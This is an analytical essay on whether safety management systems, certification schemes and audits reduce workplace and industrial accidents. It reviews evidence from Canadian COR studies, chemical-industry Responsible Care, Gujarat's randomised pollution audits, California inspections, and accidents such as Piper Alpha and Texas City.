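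### Canadian certificates and reclassified injuries

Several Canadian provinces have an audited scheme called the Certificate of Recognition, and researchers can use insurance claims to track worker injuries at thousands of firms. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of an Occupational Health and Safety Management System Certification Program* (McLeod and Macpherson, 2024) matched 14,377 certified firms in Alberta with 11,338 uncertified ones between 2000 and 2015. *Does having a certified occupational health and safety management system lead to ...* (Macpherson and McLeod, 2026) matched 346 certified firms in Ontario with 310 uncertified ones between 2009 and 2020. Both studies used difference-in-differences, so the table gives the change at certified firms relative to the change at uncertified ones.

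| Injury rate | Alberta | Ontario |
|---|---|---|
| Injuries with time off work | 14% lower | 28% lower |
| All disabling injuries | 3% lower | – |
| High-impact injuries | – | 20% lower |
| Injuries without time off work | – | No change |

Disabling injuries include those that keep someone off work and those that put someone on modified duties. Suppose an Alberta firm has 50 of each. If injuries with time off fall by 14 per cent, from 50 to 43, while all disabling injuries fall by only 3 per cent, from 100 to 97, then injuries with modified duties must have risen from 50 to 54. Four of the seven cases no longer counted as time off have moved to modified duties, so the real improvement is three injuries in a hundred.

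Sivaraj, Macpherson and McLeod (2026), in *Evaluating a new voluntary occupational health and safety management system program*, acknowledged that greater use of modified work might explain the Alberta result. The Partnership for Work, Health and Safety, the research group behind these studies, found that modified work was becoming more common at all certified firms in neighbouring British Columbia. Returning to lighter duties may help an injured worker recover and keep a full wage, but the accident has still happened.

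The Ontario result is harder to explain by reclassification. Suppose certified firms began with 100 injuries with time off and 300 without. Keeping 28 more injured people at work would have raised the second category to 328, an increase of about 9 per cent. The confidence interval for that category runs from 8 per cent fewer to 8 per cent more, so if the proportions were anything like these, reclassification is unlikely to account for the whole fall in injuries with time off. The reduction in high-impact injuries also suggests that safety really improved.

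The Infrastructure Health and Safety Association, which runs the Ontario scheme, overstates the evidence when it advertises in its *COR Safer Workplaces Billboard* that certified workplaces are "proven to be 28% safer". Macpherson and McLeod found no effect in small firms or outside construction, and warned that the construction result might partly reflect which firms chose to apply. The 28 per cent figure also covers only injuries that led to time off work.

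Results for small firms were also disappointing in Alberta, where accidents fell no more among employers with the small-employer version of the certificate than among those with no certificate. A business with eight workers may have nobody to spare for keeping records, and its owner probably already knows the hazards. Results were less consistent across industries. The Ontario certificate seemed to work in construction, while the Spanish firms benefited only in manufacturing.

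Ontario's workplace insurer started another scheme in November 2019. Firms choose several safety topics, have up to a year to complete an action plan covering them, and receive premium rebates as they progress. Sivaraj and colleagues matched 1,680 participating firms with firms that never joined, and followed them for up to four years. They found no statistically significant effect on injuries and illnesses that led to time off work. After they excluded COVID-19 claims, the rate was 9 per cent lower than expected among firms that joined in the first few months and 11 per cent lower among those that joined in the following year.

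Excluding COVID-19 claims is reasonable when estimating the effect on ordinary injuries, since the scheme began before anyone could have planned for a pandemic. But a safety management system is also supposed to help a firm notice and control new hazards. With COVID-19 claims included, firms that joined early had 23 per cent more claims than expected in the first year. The confidence interval ran from no increase to a 52 per cent increase, and these firms may simply have had more exposed staff. Even so, the result gives little support to the idea that a system designed around familiar hazards prepares a firm for an unfamiliar one.

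Participating manufacturers did best, with 19 per cent fewer injuries, excluding COVID-19 cases. Healthcare and construction firms showed no clear improvement. The researchers analysed many groups, so chance may have made some look better or worse than they were. They also compared their results with earlier ones, including a "15% reduction" in Denmark. That figure is the difference between certified and uncertified workplaces. Nearly all of the difference existed before certification, and Dyreborg and colleagues concluded that their study did not support an effect.

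Together, these studies make it plausible that a management system reduces ordinary injuries by about 10 to 20 per cent in larger firms that run it seriously, but they don't justify promising that reduction to every firm that obtains a certificate.

### When the law requires a system

A law requiring safety management systems reaches careless firms, which have more to improve and which a voluntary scheme would mostly miss. But if the law applies to every firm, researchers have no exempt firms to use as a comparison, so they usually have to compare accidents before and after it, when equipment, training and much else were also changing.

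California has required most employers to have a written injury prevention programme since 1991. John Mendeloff and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, evaluated the rule in 2012. When inspectors found that employers had failed to carry out specific parts of the programme, such as training workers or investigating injuries, injury rates at those employers fell by more than 20 per cent over the next two years. Fewer than 5 per cent of inspections led to such findings. Inspectors more often cited employers for having no written programme, and those citations did little to reduce injuries. Some of the 20 per cent fall may reflect chance, since inspectors often visit after a bad year, but the difference between the two kinds of citation suggests that requiring a programme achieves little unless someone checks that employers carry it out.

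Research on safety laws in general is broadly consistent with this. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a systematic review, found that legislation helps prevent accidents, but only modestly. Enforcement seemed to work more consistently, though its effects were also small.

In shipping, the International Safety Management Code became compulsory for passenger ships, tankers and bulk carriers in 1998, and for most other large cargo ships in 2002. According to the insurer Allianz, the world lost more than 200 ships a year in the 1990s and 27 in 2024. Losses had been falling before the Code, and better navigation, newer ships and port inspections also contributed. Ernestos Tzannatos and Dimitris Kokotos (2009) studied accidents to Greek ships and found that human error accounted for a smaller share after the Code took effect, as might be expected of a management code.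 However, this finding depends on investigators' judgements about causes, and the share can fall even if the number of accidents does not.

Aviation has better records. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) estimated that a passenger boarding a commercial flight anywhere in the world had about a 1 in 1.3 million risk of dying in an accident or attack in 1988–1997, 1 in 2.7 million in 1998–2007 and 1 in 7.9 million in 2008–2017. The risk roughly halved between the first two decades, then fell by about two thirds in the decade when many regulators began to require safety management systems. This timing is consistent with the systems reducing deaths, but airlines had also been installing better terrain warnings, and countries introduced the requirement at different times.

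The record of American airlines shows why timing is weak evidence that compulsory safety management systems reduce accidents. From February 2009 to April 2018, the airlines and their regional partners had no accident that killed a passenger. The federal rule did not require them to have a safety management system until March 2018. Some had adopted one voluntarily by then, so the systems may have helped, but the legal requirement can't explain the safe years before it.

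A system can also collect the right information without anyone acting on it. In January 2025 an army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. The Federal Aviation Administration, which controls American air traffic, has its own safety management system. Investigators found 85 occasions in its records since October 2021 when a helicopter and an airliner had passed very close to each other near the airport, which is the kind of warning such a system is meant to find.

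Canada has required railways to have safety management systems since 2001. In July 2013 an unattended oil train rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic and exploded, killing 47 people. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada found that the railway had written its system in 2002, started to implement it only in 2010, and still wasn't using it effectively. A few months after the accident, the Auditor General reported that the government had completed only 26 per cent of its planned audits of such systems over three years. In 2021 the Auditor General found that the government still couldn't show whether its oversight had made the railways safer. The Canadian case is a poor test of what a working system achieves, but it shows that a legal requirement may change little by itself.

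No offshore platform in British waters has had a disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since the government began to require safety cases. The Piper Alpha fire, in 1988, was the only such disaster in the British industry's first 20 years or so. If the true rate had stayed at one every 20 years, the chance of none in the following 38 years would still be about 15 per cent (e^−1.9). The clean record is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that safety cases prevent disasters.

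Chemical plants have more accidents, most of them much smaller. American plants covered by the Environmental Protection Agency's accident prevention rule reported about 150 a year between 2004 and 2013, and about 100 a year between 2016 and 2020. The rule applied in both periods, so its introduction does not explain the fall. Researchers can compare members of the chemical industry's own Responsible Care scheme with non-members, but they cannot make the same comparison for the federal rule because it is compulsory for any plant with enough dangerous chemicals.

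### Why rare accidents defeat measurement

In 2007 Lynda Robson and colleagues published a systematic review of voluntary and compulsory safety management systems. They examined more than 4,000 papers and found 13 that met their criteria. The results were mostly favourable; some studies found no effect, and none found harm. However, they judged the evidence too weak to recommend for or against the systems.

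Five years later, the ATSB reviewed the evidence to see what it meant for aviation, shipping and rail. Its search found 2,009 articles, of which 37 qualified. Only 14 concerned systems meant to prevent rare, severe accidents, and none of the 37 came from the railways. Eighteen studies relied entirely on people's own reports of safety. This is a serious weakness, because a manager who thinks well of the company may rate both its safety system and its safety record highly, even if neither deserves it. The one randomised trial did not measure whether safety outcomes improved.

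Only four of the 37 studies tested objective safety results in industries with major hazards. One used a standard audit at European plants and found that the scores predicted neither injuries that led to time off work nor releases of dangerous material. Another, of British offshore installations, linked lower accident rates to managers' commitment and to health programmes. A third, the study by Elliott and colleagues, found no clear link between everyday injuries and chemical accidents. None of the three shows that adopting a management system prevents disasters.

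The ATSB's conclusions are more favourable than this evidence warrants. Its summary says that these systems do appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, but its discussion says that even the latest research is "unable" to answer the question adequately. The two studies of certified firms behind the favourable finding covered workplace accidents in manufacturing and chemicals, so they do not support a claim about air crashes.

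The effect of management systems on accidents is hard to measure, mostly because a study needs many accidents to detect it. Suppose a system reduces accidents by 20 per cent, the effect Viswanathan and colleagues estimated for injuries. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this at the usual 5 per cent significance level, a study needs about 350 accidents among plants without the system and about 280 among an equal number of plants with it.

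To test whether a management system reduces ordinary injuries, researchers would need one year's data from about 50 plants with the system and 50 without, if a plant without it has seven injuries a year. To test whether it reduces explosions with a yearly chance of 1 in 500 per plant, they would need 175,000 plant-years in each group, which would take 175 years with 1,000 plants in each. The lack of evidence that management systems prevent major accidents therefore doesn't show that they fail to.

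The ATSB cites a 2006 review by Isadore Rosenthal, Paul Kleindorfer and Michael Elliott, which found that accidents had fallen less than expected after companies adopted management systems. Most practitioners still believed that an "effective" system was the key to prevention, and blamed the shortfall on companies that had not adopted effective ones. They may be right, but no accident could count against their belief if people call a system effective only when no accident follows. To test the belief, someone would have to judge the systems first and then count the accidents that follow.

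Defenders of management systems sometimes reply that nobody has run a randomised trial of parachutes either. The ATSB accepts this argument for some components, such as accident investigation, since a company that doesn't know why a valve failed can't easily prevent the next failure. The argument is strong for a relief valve test, where the physics is clear, but much weaker for a complete system with dozens of components. The ATSB warns that adding components may take time and money from the few that matter.

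Deaths at work are rarer than injuries but more common than disasters. In South Korea, the accident rate at the 100 largest construction companies fell by 67 per cent between 2006 and 2011, as safety management systems spread among them, but the rate of fatal accidents fell by only about 10 per cent. Without a comparison group, neither fall is good evidence of the systems' effect. Still, the gap between them is a reason not to assume that a system that reduces ordinary injuries will reduce deaths as much, let alone explosions or air crashes.

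## Responsible Care before and after compulsory outside certification

The American chemical industry's Responsible Care programme makes it somewhat easier to separate the effect of safety certification from the effect of choosing to seek it. From 1988, members reported their own compliance with the programme's codes of practice, and from 2005 they all had to obtain certification from outside auditors. Many had joined long before the industry decided to require certification, so researchers can compare the same companies under the same pledge before and after outside audits.

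Companies in Responsible Care pledged to follow codes of practice but did not promise zero accidents. The case therefore tests what an audit adds to a promise about process, but it can't show what an audit would add to a zero-harm target.

### Members' own declarations

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, now called the American Chemistry Council, started Responsible Care in response to the Bhopal disaster and the public's growing distrust. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) reports that the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent between 1980 and 1990. Industry polls also found that people who didn't live near a plant saw little difference between chemical companies, so an accident at a careless company could also hurt careful ones.

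Every company in the association had to adopt ten principles and six codes, which contained over 100 management practices. The codes covered process safety, workers' health, pollution, distribution, the handling of products, and emergency planning with neighbours. They prescribed activities but let each company decide what results to aim for. For example, the pollution code required members to keep reducing waste but didn't say by how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

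Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the codes, but it never expelled one. A member of its board described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Enforcement was weak partly because anti-trust law often limits the penalties that competing companies can impose on one another.

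The programme also required plants to make their safety and environmental policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, checked this by telephoning 192 member plants and asking nine questions about their policies. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 per cent of the plants responded and that 17 per cent of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question.

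In 1996 the association introduced a peer review, in which people from other chemical companies examined how a member ran the programme at its headquarters and plants. The reviewers did not look for breaches of the law or measure emissions. When the campaigners repeated their calls in 1998, only 25 per cent of plants were willing and able to give the required information. This may be an improvement on 1992, when one plant in ten answered everything, but three quarters of plants were still breaking a promise that took almost no effort to keep. The calls suggest that a chief executive's signature was poor evidence of what happened at the plants, although a plant that won't answer a stranger's questions is not necessarily dangerous.

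The programme still seems to have protected the industry's reputation. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Michael Barnett and Andrew King (2008) found that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other chemical firms after a major industry crisis than before it, and that this harm decreased once Responsible Care existed. A programme can have this effect without making any plant safer, as long as outsiders believe in it.

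### Fewer accidents but more pollution

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) was the first study of whether the programme reduced accidents. It covered 2,963 plants between 1988 and 2001 and counted accidents that killed at least one worker or put at least three in hospital. Member plants had 1.59 of these accidents per 100 plants a year, compared with 1.12 at other plants, according to the researchers' presentation *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* But members may have had more dangerous plants to begin with, which would hide any benefit of joining in this comparison.

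To get round this, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran looked for something that made a firm more likely to join but did not directly affect its accidents. They chose the share of a firm's toxic emissions that the law classed as hazardous air pollutants. A firm with a high share had to install pollution controls anyway, so it could meet the programme's pollution code at little extra cost and join for the publicity. The equipment that removes these pollutants from waste gases does little to prevent falls or explosions. If firms with a high share joined more often and also had fewer accidents than otherwise expected, membership was the likely reason for the lower number of accidents.

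The table gives their estimates of accidents per 100 member plants a year.

| Kind of accident | Without the programme | With the programme | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.31 | 1.32 | 2.99 (69%) |
| Related to process safety or the codes | 6.70 | 0.95 | 5.75 (86%) |
| Fatal | 1.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 (not significant) |

These figures can't all be right. The accidents in the second row are a subset of those in the first, so they can't number 6.70 when the total is 4.31. The first row also implies that without the programme, member plants would have had nearly four times as many accidents as non-members had. The first two reductions are statistically significant only at the 10 per cent level.

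When Finger and Gamper-Rabindran instead matched member plants with similar non-member plants, they found only 0.66 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year. Members had 1.59, so that would be a reduction of about 30 per cent. Matching accounts only for differences that researchers can measure, so it may understate the benefit if members ran more dangerous processes. Some reduction in accidents is plausible, but the 69 per cent figure is too sensitive to the choice of method to rely on.

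The results for pollution were worse. King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members, and members then reduced their emissions more slowly than non-members. The difference in speed was no longer statistically significant when they controlled for fixed differences between firms, but that test could draw only on the few firms that joined or left during the study. They concluded that the programme had probably not sped up its members' improvement, and were more cautious about whether it had slowed that improvement.

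Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, found a clearer harm. They estimated from data on 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing nearly four years of progress. Firms report their own emissions, and King and Lenox acknowledged that members might look dirtier because they reported more carefully. This could explain part of the gap, just as better reporting can raise a site's injury count.

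Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast between accidents and pollution to what each costs a firm. An accident can raise a firm's insurance premiums and lead to claims for damages, and workers have their own reasons to avoid one. More attention from senior managers may be enough to prevent some accidents, and the programme encouraged that attention by making chief executives report to one another at regional meetings. Cutting pollution often requires new equipment, and the law did not restrict several of the chemicals involved, so a firm might spend the money and gain nothing. On this account, an unaudited pledge works where members already have other reasons to keep it.

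### Certification from 2005

By 2002 the programme was losing support. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013) reports that the law by then covered 75 per cent of the programme's original activities, up from 13 per cent in 1988. In June 2002 the association approved compulsory certification. Members had to complete their first audits between 2005 and 2007 and renew the certificate every three years. Auditors from accredited firms visit each member's headquarters and a sample of its plants to check that it has a management system and can demonstrate progress.

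Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, compared how member and non-member plants changed after 2005, using data on 1,136 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no statistically significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. The result held when they accounted for the possibility that a firm's safety record had influenced its decision to join.

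Their 2014 paper used a larger sample of 1,460 plants, and its yearly accident counts show how little evidence they had.

| | 1995–2004 | 2005–2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents at member plants | 32 (3.2 a year) | 23 (3.8 a year) |
| Accidents at other plants | 59 (5.9 a year) | 36 (6.0 a year) |

Accidents rose by about 20 per cent at member plants and 2 per cent at the others, so members had about 18 per cent more accidents after 2005 than if they had followed the other plants' trend (1.20/1.02 ≈ 1.18). If accidents are independent and the number of plants in each group stayed about the same, the standard error of the logarithm of this ratio is √(1/32 + 1/23 + 1/59 + 1/36) ≈ 0.35. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 40 per cent fewer accidents than expected to more than twice as many. The regression by Li and colleagues, which allows for other differences between plants, is also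 consistent with certification having prevented up to about half of members' accidents.

In an appendix from 2017, Li and colleagues also applied Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's method to their own data. Membership had no significant effect on accidents from 1995 to 2004, but seemed to reduce them from 2005 to 2010, at the 10 per cent significance level. This apparent improvement is weak evidence that certification helped, because the method works only if the share of hazardous pollutants predicts which firms belong, and in the later period it didn't. In the earlier period, firms with a high share were, if anything, less likely to be members, the opposite of what Finger and Gamper-Rabindran had found.

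### The claim that certification reduced pollution

Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on emissions. Some accounts of Responsible Care credit certification with reducing pollution, but that claim goes back to a preliminary draft of the study from May 2013, in which Vidovic and colleagues reported a statistically significant fall in members' emissions compared with those of other plants. By December, they had revised the analysis and described the average effect as statistically insignificant.

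The December draft suggests how the effect could appear in one analysis but not in another. In a simple comparison, the gap in emissions between member and non-member plants shrank by about 58,000 pounds after certification began, but both groups cut their emissions by about the same percentage. Member plants already polluted more, so the same percentage cut removed more pounds. If a member plant emits 200 tonnes and another plant 100, and both cut their emissions by a quarter, the gap shrinks from 100 tonnes to 75 even if certification has no effect.

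The December draft found some sign of an effect in 2009 and 2010. Certification may have taken several years to work, but those two years also followed a deep recession, which may have reduced output more at some kinds of plant than at others.

### Why certification had no visible effect

Li and colleagues suggested that safety already served firms' interests, so members were following the safety codes before any auditor arrived. They cited the early draft of the pollution study to argue that certification helped only where the programme had been failing. The final study undermines this argument, because if self-interest were the whole explanation, auditors should have made a visible difference to pollution, where firms had less reason to act on their own. Texas City also shows that a company can neglect process safety even when an explosion would be very expensive.

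Non-members may also have caught up. OSHA's 1992 rule and the Environmental Protection Agency's 1996 rule made many plants do much of what the codes required, whether or not they belonged to the association. King and Lenox found that pollution fell faster across the industry after 1990, while members improved no faster than they had before. Catching up is a good explanation for why membership made less difference over time, but a weaker one for why an audit added nothing in 2005, unless many non-members had obtained their own certificates under other standards.

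The small number of accidents alone is enough to explain the lack of a significant result. By the calculation in the previous section, reliably detecting a 20 per cent reduction takes about 630 accidents, but the larger sample had only 150. Member plants had no accidents in 2009, and some analyses by Li and colleagues show a significant benefit for that year alone. But member plants also had none in 2004, before certification became compulsory, and had five in 2010.

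The timing of certification makes any real effect harder to detect. Members knew from 2002 that audits were coming, and any improvements they made in preparation would count towards the period before certification. The study also treated every member plant as certified from 2005, although some companies may not have completed their audits until 2007. Comparing 2008–2010 with 1995–2004 avoids the second problem, and members then did about 8 per cent better than expected. That figure is very weak evidence, because it rests on only seven accidents at member plants.

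Li and colleagues also had to guess which firms belonged to the association from 2002 to 2004. They report that the association refused to tell them despite repeated calls and emails, so they assumed that firms listed in both 2001 and 2005 had been members throughout. The association had introduced outside audits to gain the public's trust, but withholding its membership records made those audits harder to evaluate.

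The remaining explanation is that the audits were weak. This is the hardest to test because none of these studies examined what the auditors found or how companies responded. The auditors visited only a sample of each company's plants, while the researchers counted accidents at all of them. If an audit improves only the plants that auditors visit, the company average will understate the effect at those plants. A plant may also improve its records without fixing hazards such as corroded pipes if the certificate requires a management system but no particular level of safety.

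The auditors also had little power if the association was unwilling to expel anyone. King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear operators set up after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The institute twice passed its assessment of a plant to the government regulator, which did its own inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. An operator that ignored the institute therefore risked losing its right to run the plant. The nuclear industry is also much smaller than the chemical industry and faced less competition, so penalties may not fully explain its success.

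On the present evidence, the rarity of accidents and the timing of the audits are enough to explain the accident result, so certification may have done nothing or may have prevented a useful share of accidents. The pollution result is harder to explain this way because every plant in the study had emissions to measure each year. That result makes it less likely that the audits had a large undetected benefit.

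### Whether members faced fewer inspections

Membership may have reduced how closely the government watched a plant. Li and Khanna (2018), in *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?*, examined OSHA's inspections of chemical plants. Many inspections follow an accident or a complaint, so safer plants will have fewer of them. Li and Khanna therefore concentrated on planned inspections, which don't depend on recent events at the plant. Members had fewer planned inspections, and those they had were possibly more lenient. Members were no less likely to be inspected overall, but planned inspections are more stringent than other kinds, so members still received significantly less attention from the regulator.

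This gave companies a reason to join that had nothing to do with preventing accidents. It could also hide a benefit of certification, if the new audits made plants safer while fewer planned inspections made them less safe. Sending inspectors elsewhere makes sense if a programme reliably identifies safer plants. But until 2005 the programme had no outside auditors, so inspectors who stayed away from member plants were relying on the companies' own accounts of their safety.

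## Why some safety audits find faults and others miss them

Weak audits remain one possible reason why certification had no visible effect on Responsible Care's members. Researchers and accident investigators have looked at other audits more closely. An audit prevents an accident only if the auditor examines the right thing, recognises the fault and reports it, and somebody then corrects it:

chance of correction = chance of examining × chance of recognising × chance of reporting × chance of correcting

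Each term is the probability that a step succeeds, given that the earlier steps did. If each of the four steps succeeds 80 per cent of the time, the audit corrects about 41 per cent of faults (0.8⁴). If equally skilled auditors report only a fifth of the faults they recognise, the figure falls to about 10 per cent.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits in each of three seasons, measures pollution and reports to the state's Pollution Control Board. A team could audit at most 15 plants a year, a firm could keep a client for only three years in a row, and the Board could bar anyone who filed false reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, while a proper audit would typically have cost about 40,000, so some auditors probably took few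 measurements or none.

*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on 473 of these plants. For 2009 and 2010, the researchers moved a randomly chosen half, approximately, of the plants to a new system. They assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 per cent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees an audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

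Late in the second year, the engineers also checked a sample of plants under the old system, which the auditors of those plants did not expect. The table compares the two systems. "Just below the limit" means 75 to 100 per cent of the legal maximum.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Dust and soot readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
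| Dust and soot readings that engineers found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 per cent of dust and soot readings were within the limit, but the engineers found that only 41 per cent were. Even if the auditors reported every compliant plant correctly, a plant with a clean report had at most a 44 per cent chance of being within the limit (41/93). Without the report, the estimate would have been 41 per cent, so the audit provided almost no information.

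Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year. They reported more truthfully under the new one, where a plant could no longer replace them and an engineer might repeat their measurements. This makes it unlikely that the new system simply attracted more honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, almost entirely because their waste water was cleaner. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were the most likely to be punished if auditors reported honestly. The Board threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in over 70 per cent of cases where it found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases where the reading was less than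 one and a half times the limit. The size of the average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping their most extreme readings lowers it to about 0.11 standard deviations.

Duflo and colleagues changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each one mattered. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. Auditors whose work the engineers had recently checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that a check could happen anywhere.

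One objection is that Gujarat's old system was so bad that almost any reform would have improved it. An accredited certifier of safety management systems has a reputation to protect and probably falsifies far less than an auditor who charges less than the cost of the work, so the size of the effect may not apply elsewhere. A pollution reading is also easier to check than a judgement about whether managers take safety seriously, because a second engineer can put a probe in the same chimney. Accreditation bodies send observers to some safety audits, but the auditor knows that the observer is there, whereas auditors in Gujarat had to take every reading without knowing whether anyone would check it.

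According to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016), manufacturers also asked the state's High Court to abolish the audits because the Board never acted on them. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the Board to act on the reports. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution*, a press release from the research centre that Duflo co-founded, reports that the Board adopted random assignment and double-checking for the whole scheme. The Board issued the new rules in 2015, five years after the experiment ended.

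### Inspectors and self-policing in the United States

No comparable experiment exists for audits of safety management, but California's safety regulator has randomly chosen some workplaces in hazardous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen but didn't. Levine (2012) told Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower compensation costs, with no discernible harm to sales, employment or business survival.

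Because the regulator chose workplaces at random, neither a bad year nor careful management can explain why it inspected one group and not the other. The 9 per cent figure is therefore better evidence than the 20 per cent that Viswanathan and colleagues estimated for certification, though it is smaller. It may also understate what inspections achieve. Every workplace on the regulator's list faced some risk of a visit, so the comparison measures the effect of an actual inspection and leaves out any improvement firms made because they feared one.

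Unlike most certifiers' auditors, these inspectors aren't chosen or paid by the employer, usually arrive without notice, look at machines and working conditions, and can issue fines. The study can't separate the effects of these features, and it concerns ordinary injuries, not major accidents.

The US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that look for their own violations, report them and correct them. In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Michael Toffel and Jodi Short (2008) found that plants that joined this scheme had fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution afterwards. But the improvement came from plants that already had clean records. Toffel and Short found no such effect among plants with poor records, where the agency most needed improvement.

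They explained the problem in terms of signalling. A promise helps a regulator tell good firms from bad ones only if bad firms find it too burdensome to make. Joining many voluntary schemes takes almost no money or effort. The agency told companies that the time and money they invested in its own waste reduction scheme was "up to you", and they could join by filling in a short online form. Admitting a violation is more burdensome, because it reveals something the regulator might never have found.

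In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), Short and Toffel found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators inspected them and their competitors heavily. Companies were less likely to keep a promise made under an explicit threat of punishment, perhaps because they had made it only to avoid the punishment. Plants with poor records also followed through less often. Self-policing therefore seems to add to government inspection but cannot replace it. A regulator that inspects companies less because they belong to a self-policing program, as OSHA did with Responsible Care, may remove part of what makes their promises work.

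### Paperwork and hazards

Even an honest auditor backed by a regulator that companies fear can miss faults by examining the wrong things. *Auditing Industrial Safety Management*, a Norwegian case study by Bjelle and Sydnes, describes companies that managed safety mainly through the experience of the people who ran the equipment, and wrote little of it down. The auditors, however, concentrated on formal documents and higher levels of management. Such an audit could underrate a safe company that lacked written procedures and overlook problems at one whose written procedures nobody used.

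In *Audit masquerade* (2024), Ben Hutchinson, Sidney Dekker and Andrew Rae classified the corrective actions in a collection of safety audit reports. Most concerned the paperwork of the management system, such as a missing signature or an out-of-date form, and very few dealt directly with a physical hazard. The researchers concluded that audits did more to provide comfort than to treat serious problems. Hutchinson said on the podcast The Safety of Work that audits involve "a lot of vested power and conflicting interests".

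Counting actions in this way is somewhat unfair to auditors. A missing signature on a valve test may be trivial, or it may mean that nobody tested the valve. At the chemical plant described earlier, the most useful correction was a rule that an engineer must sign for new ingredients, which a researcher would probably have counted as paperwork. Only a site visit would show whether correcting a document had changed the work. Still, if auditors on high-hazard sites rarely ask anyone to change a machine, a pipe or a way of working, they are probably missing physical faults.

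In *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024) examined 44 reports on major accidents to find what investigators thought the audits should have done. Some auditors had seen a threat but misjudged how serious it was. Others had reported a problem that was left to get worse, or had been unclear about the audit's purpose. Some had concentrated on paperwork. Others had missed the threat altogether while praising the site, which Hutchinson and colleagues call "failing silently".

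Because all 44 reports concern accidents, they can't show how often audits fail. Investigators also know which fault mattered, whereas the auditor saw it among hundreds of others. Practitioners have a better opinion of audits. Risktec's *Internal auditing of process safety* reports a survey in which a majority of them believed that audits uncover major hazards a site didn't know about. Only about 30 per cent agreed that a major accident soon after an audit would mean the audit had failed. This may be partly because an audit checks only a sample, so even a competent auditor will miss some faults. But if an accident doesn't count against an audit, auditors need another way to find out when they are wrong, such as Gujarat's repeated measurements.

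### Piper Alpha, Texas City, the Nimrod and the 737 MAX

On the oil platform Piper Alpha, a permit system was supposed to tell each shift which equipment was out of use. On 6 July 1988, a maintenance crew removed a relief valve from a pump. The night shift, unaware of this, started the pump, and gas escaped and exploded. Lord Cullen's public inquiry found that workers had routinely departed from the permit procedure, and that the company's audits had not exposed this. A government inspector had visited only weeks before, partly to follow up an earlier death that involved the same system, and was satisfied. Cullen judged the inspections too superficial to test whether the platform was safe. The inspector would have needed to compare permits with the work in progress over more than one shift, but had little time on board.

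Auditors did find another fault on Piper Alpha. The crew switched the fire pumps to manual whenever divers were in the water, so that the pumps couldn't suck them in. Five years before the fire, auditors had recommended leaving the pumps on automatic unless divers were working near the intakes, but the platform's managers didn't make the change. HSM's *Why safety audits fail* recounts that the pumps were on manual that night and nobody could reach them to start them. The trade magazine also describes audit reports left in cupboards with the columns for who will act and by when still empty.

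The Texas City explosion also resulted mainly from a failure to correct known faults. That day, operators filled a tower whose level gauge was misleading and whose alarm didn't sound. Auditors and consultants had been reporting poorly maintained equipment at the refinery for years, and the CSB described the managers' response as "too little, too late". The Baker Panel found that BP's audits mostly checked whether legally required systems existed, not how well they worked, and that the same deficiencies kept recurring. BP relied largely on its own staff as auditors. Outsiders might have been blunter, but the site's managers had already received many reports of problems and had not fixed the causes.

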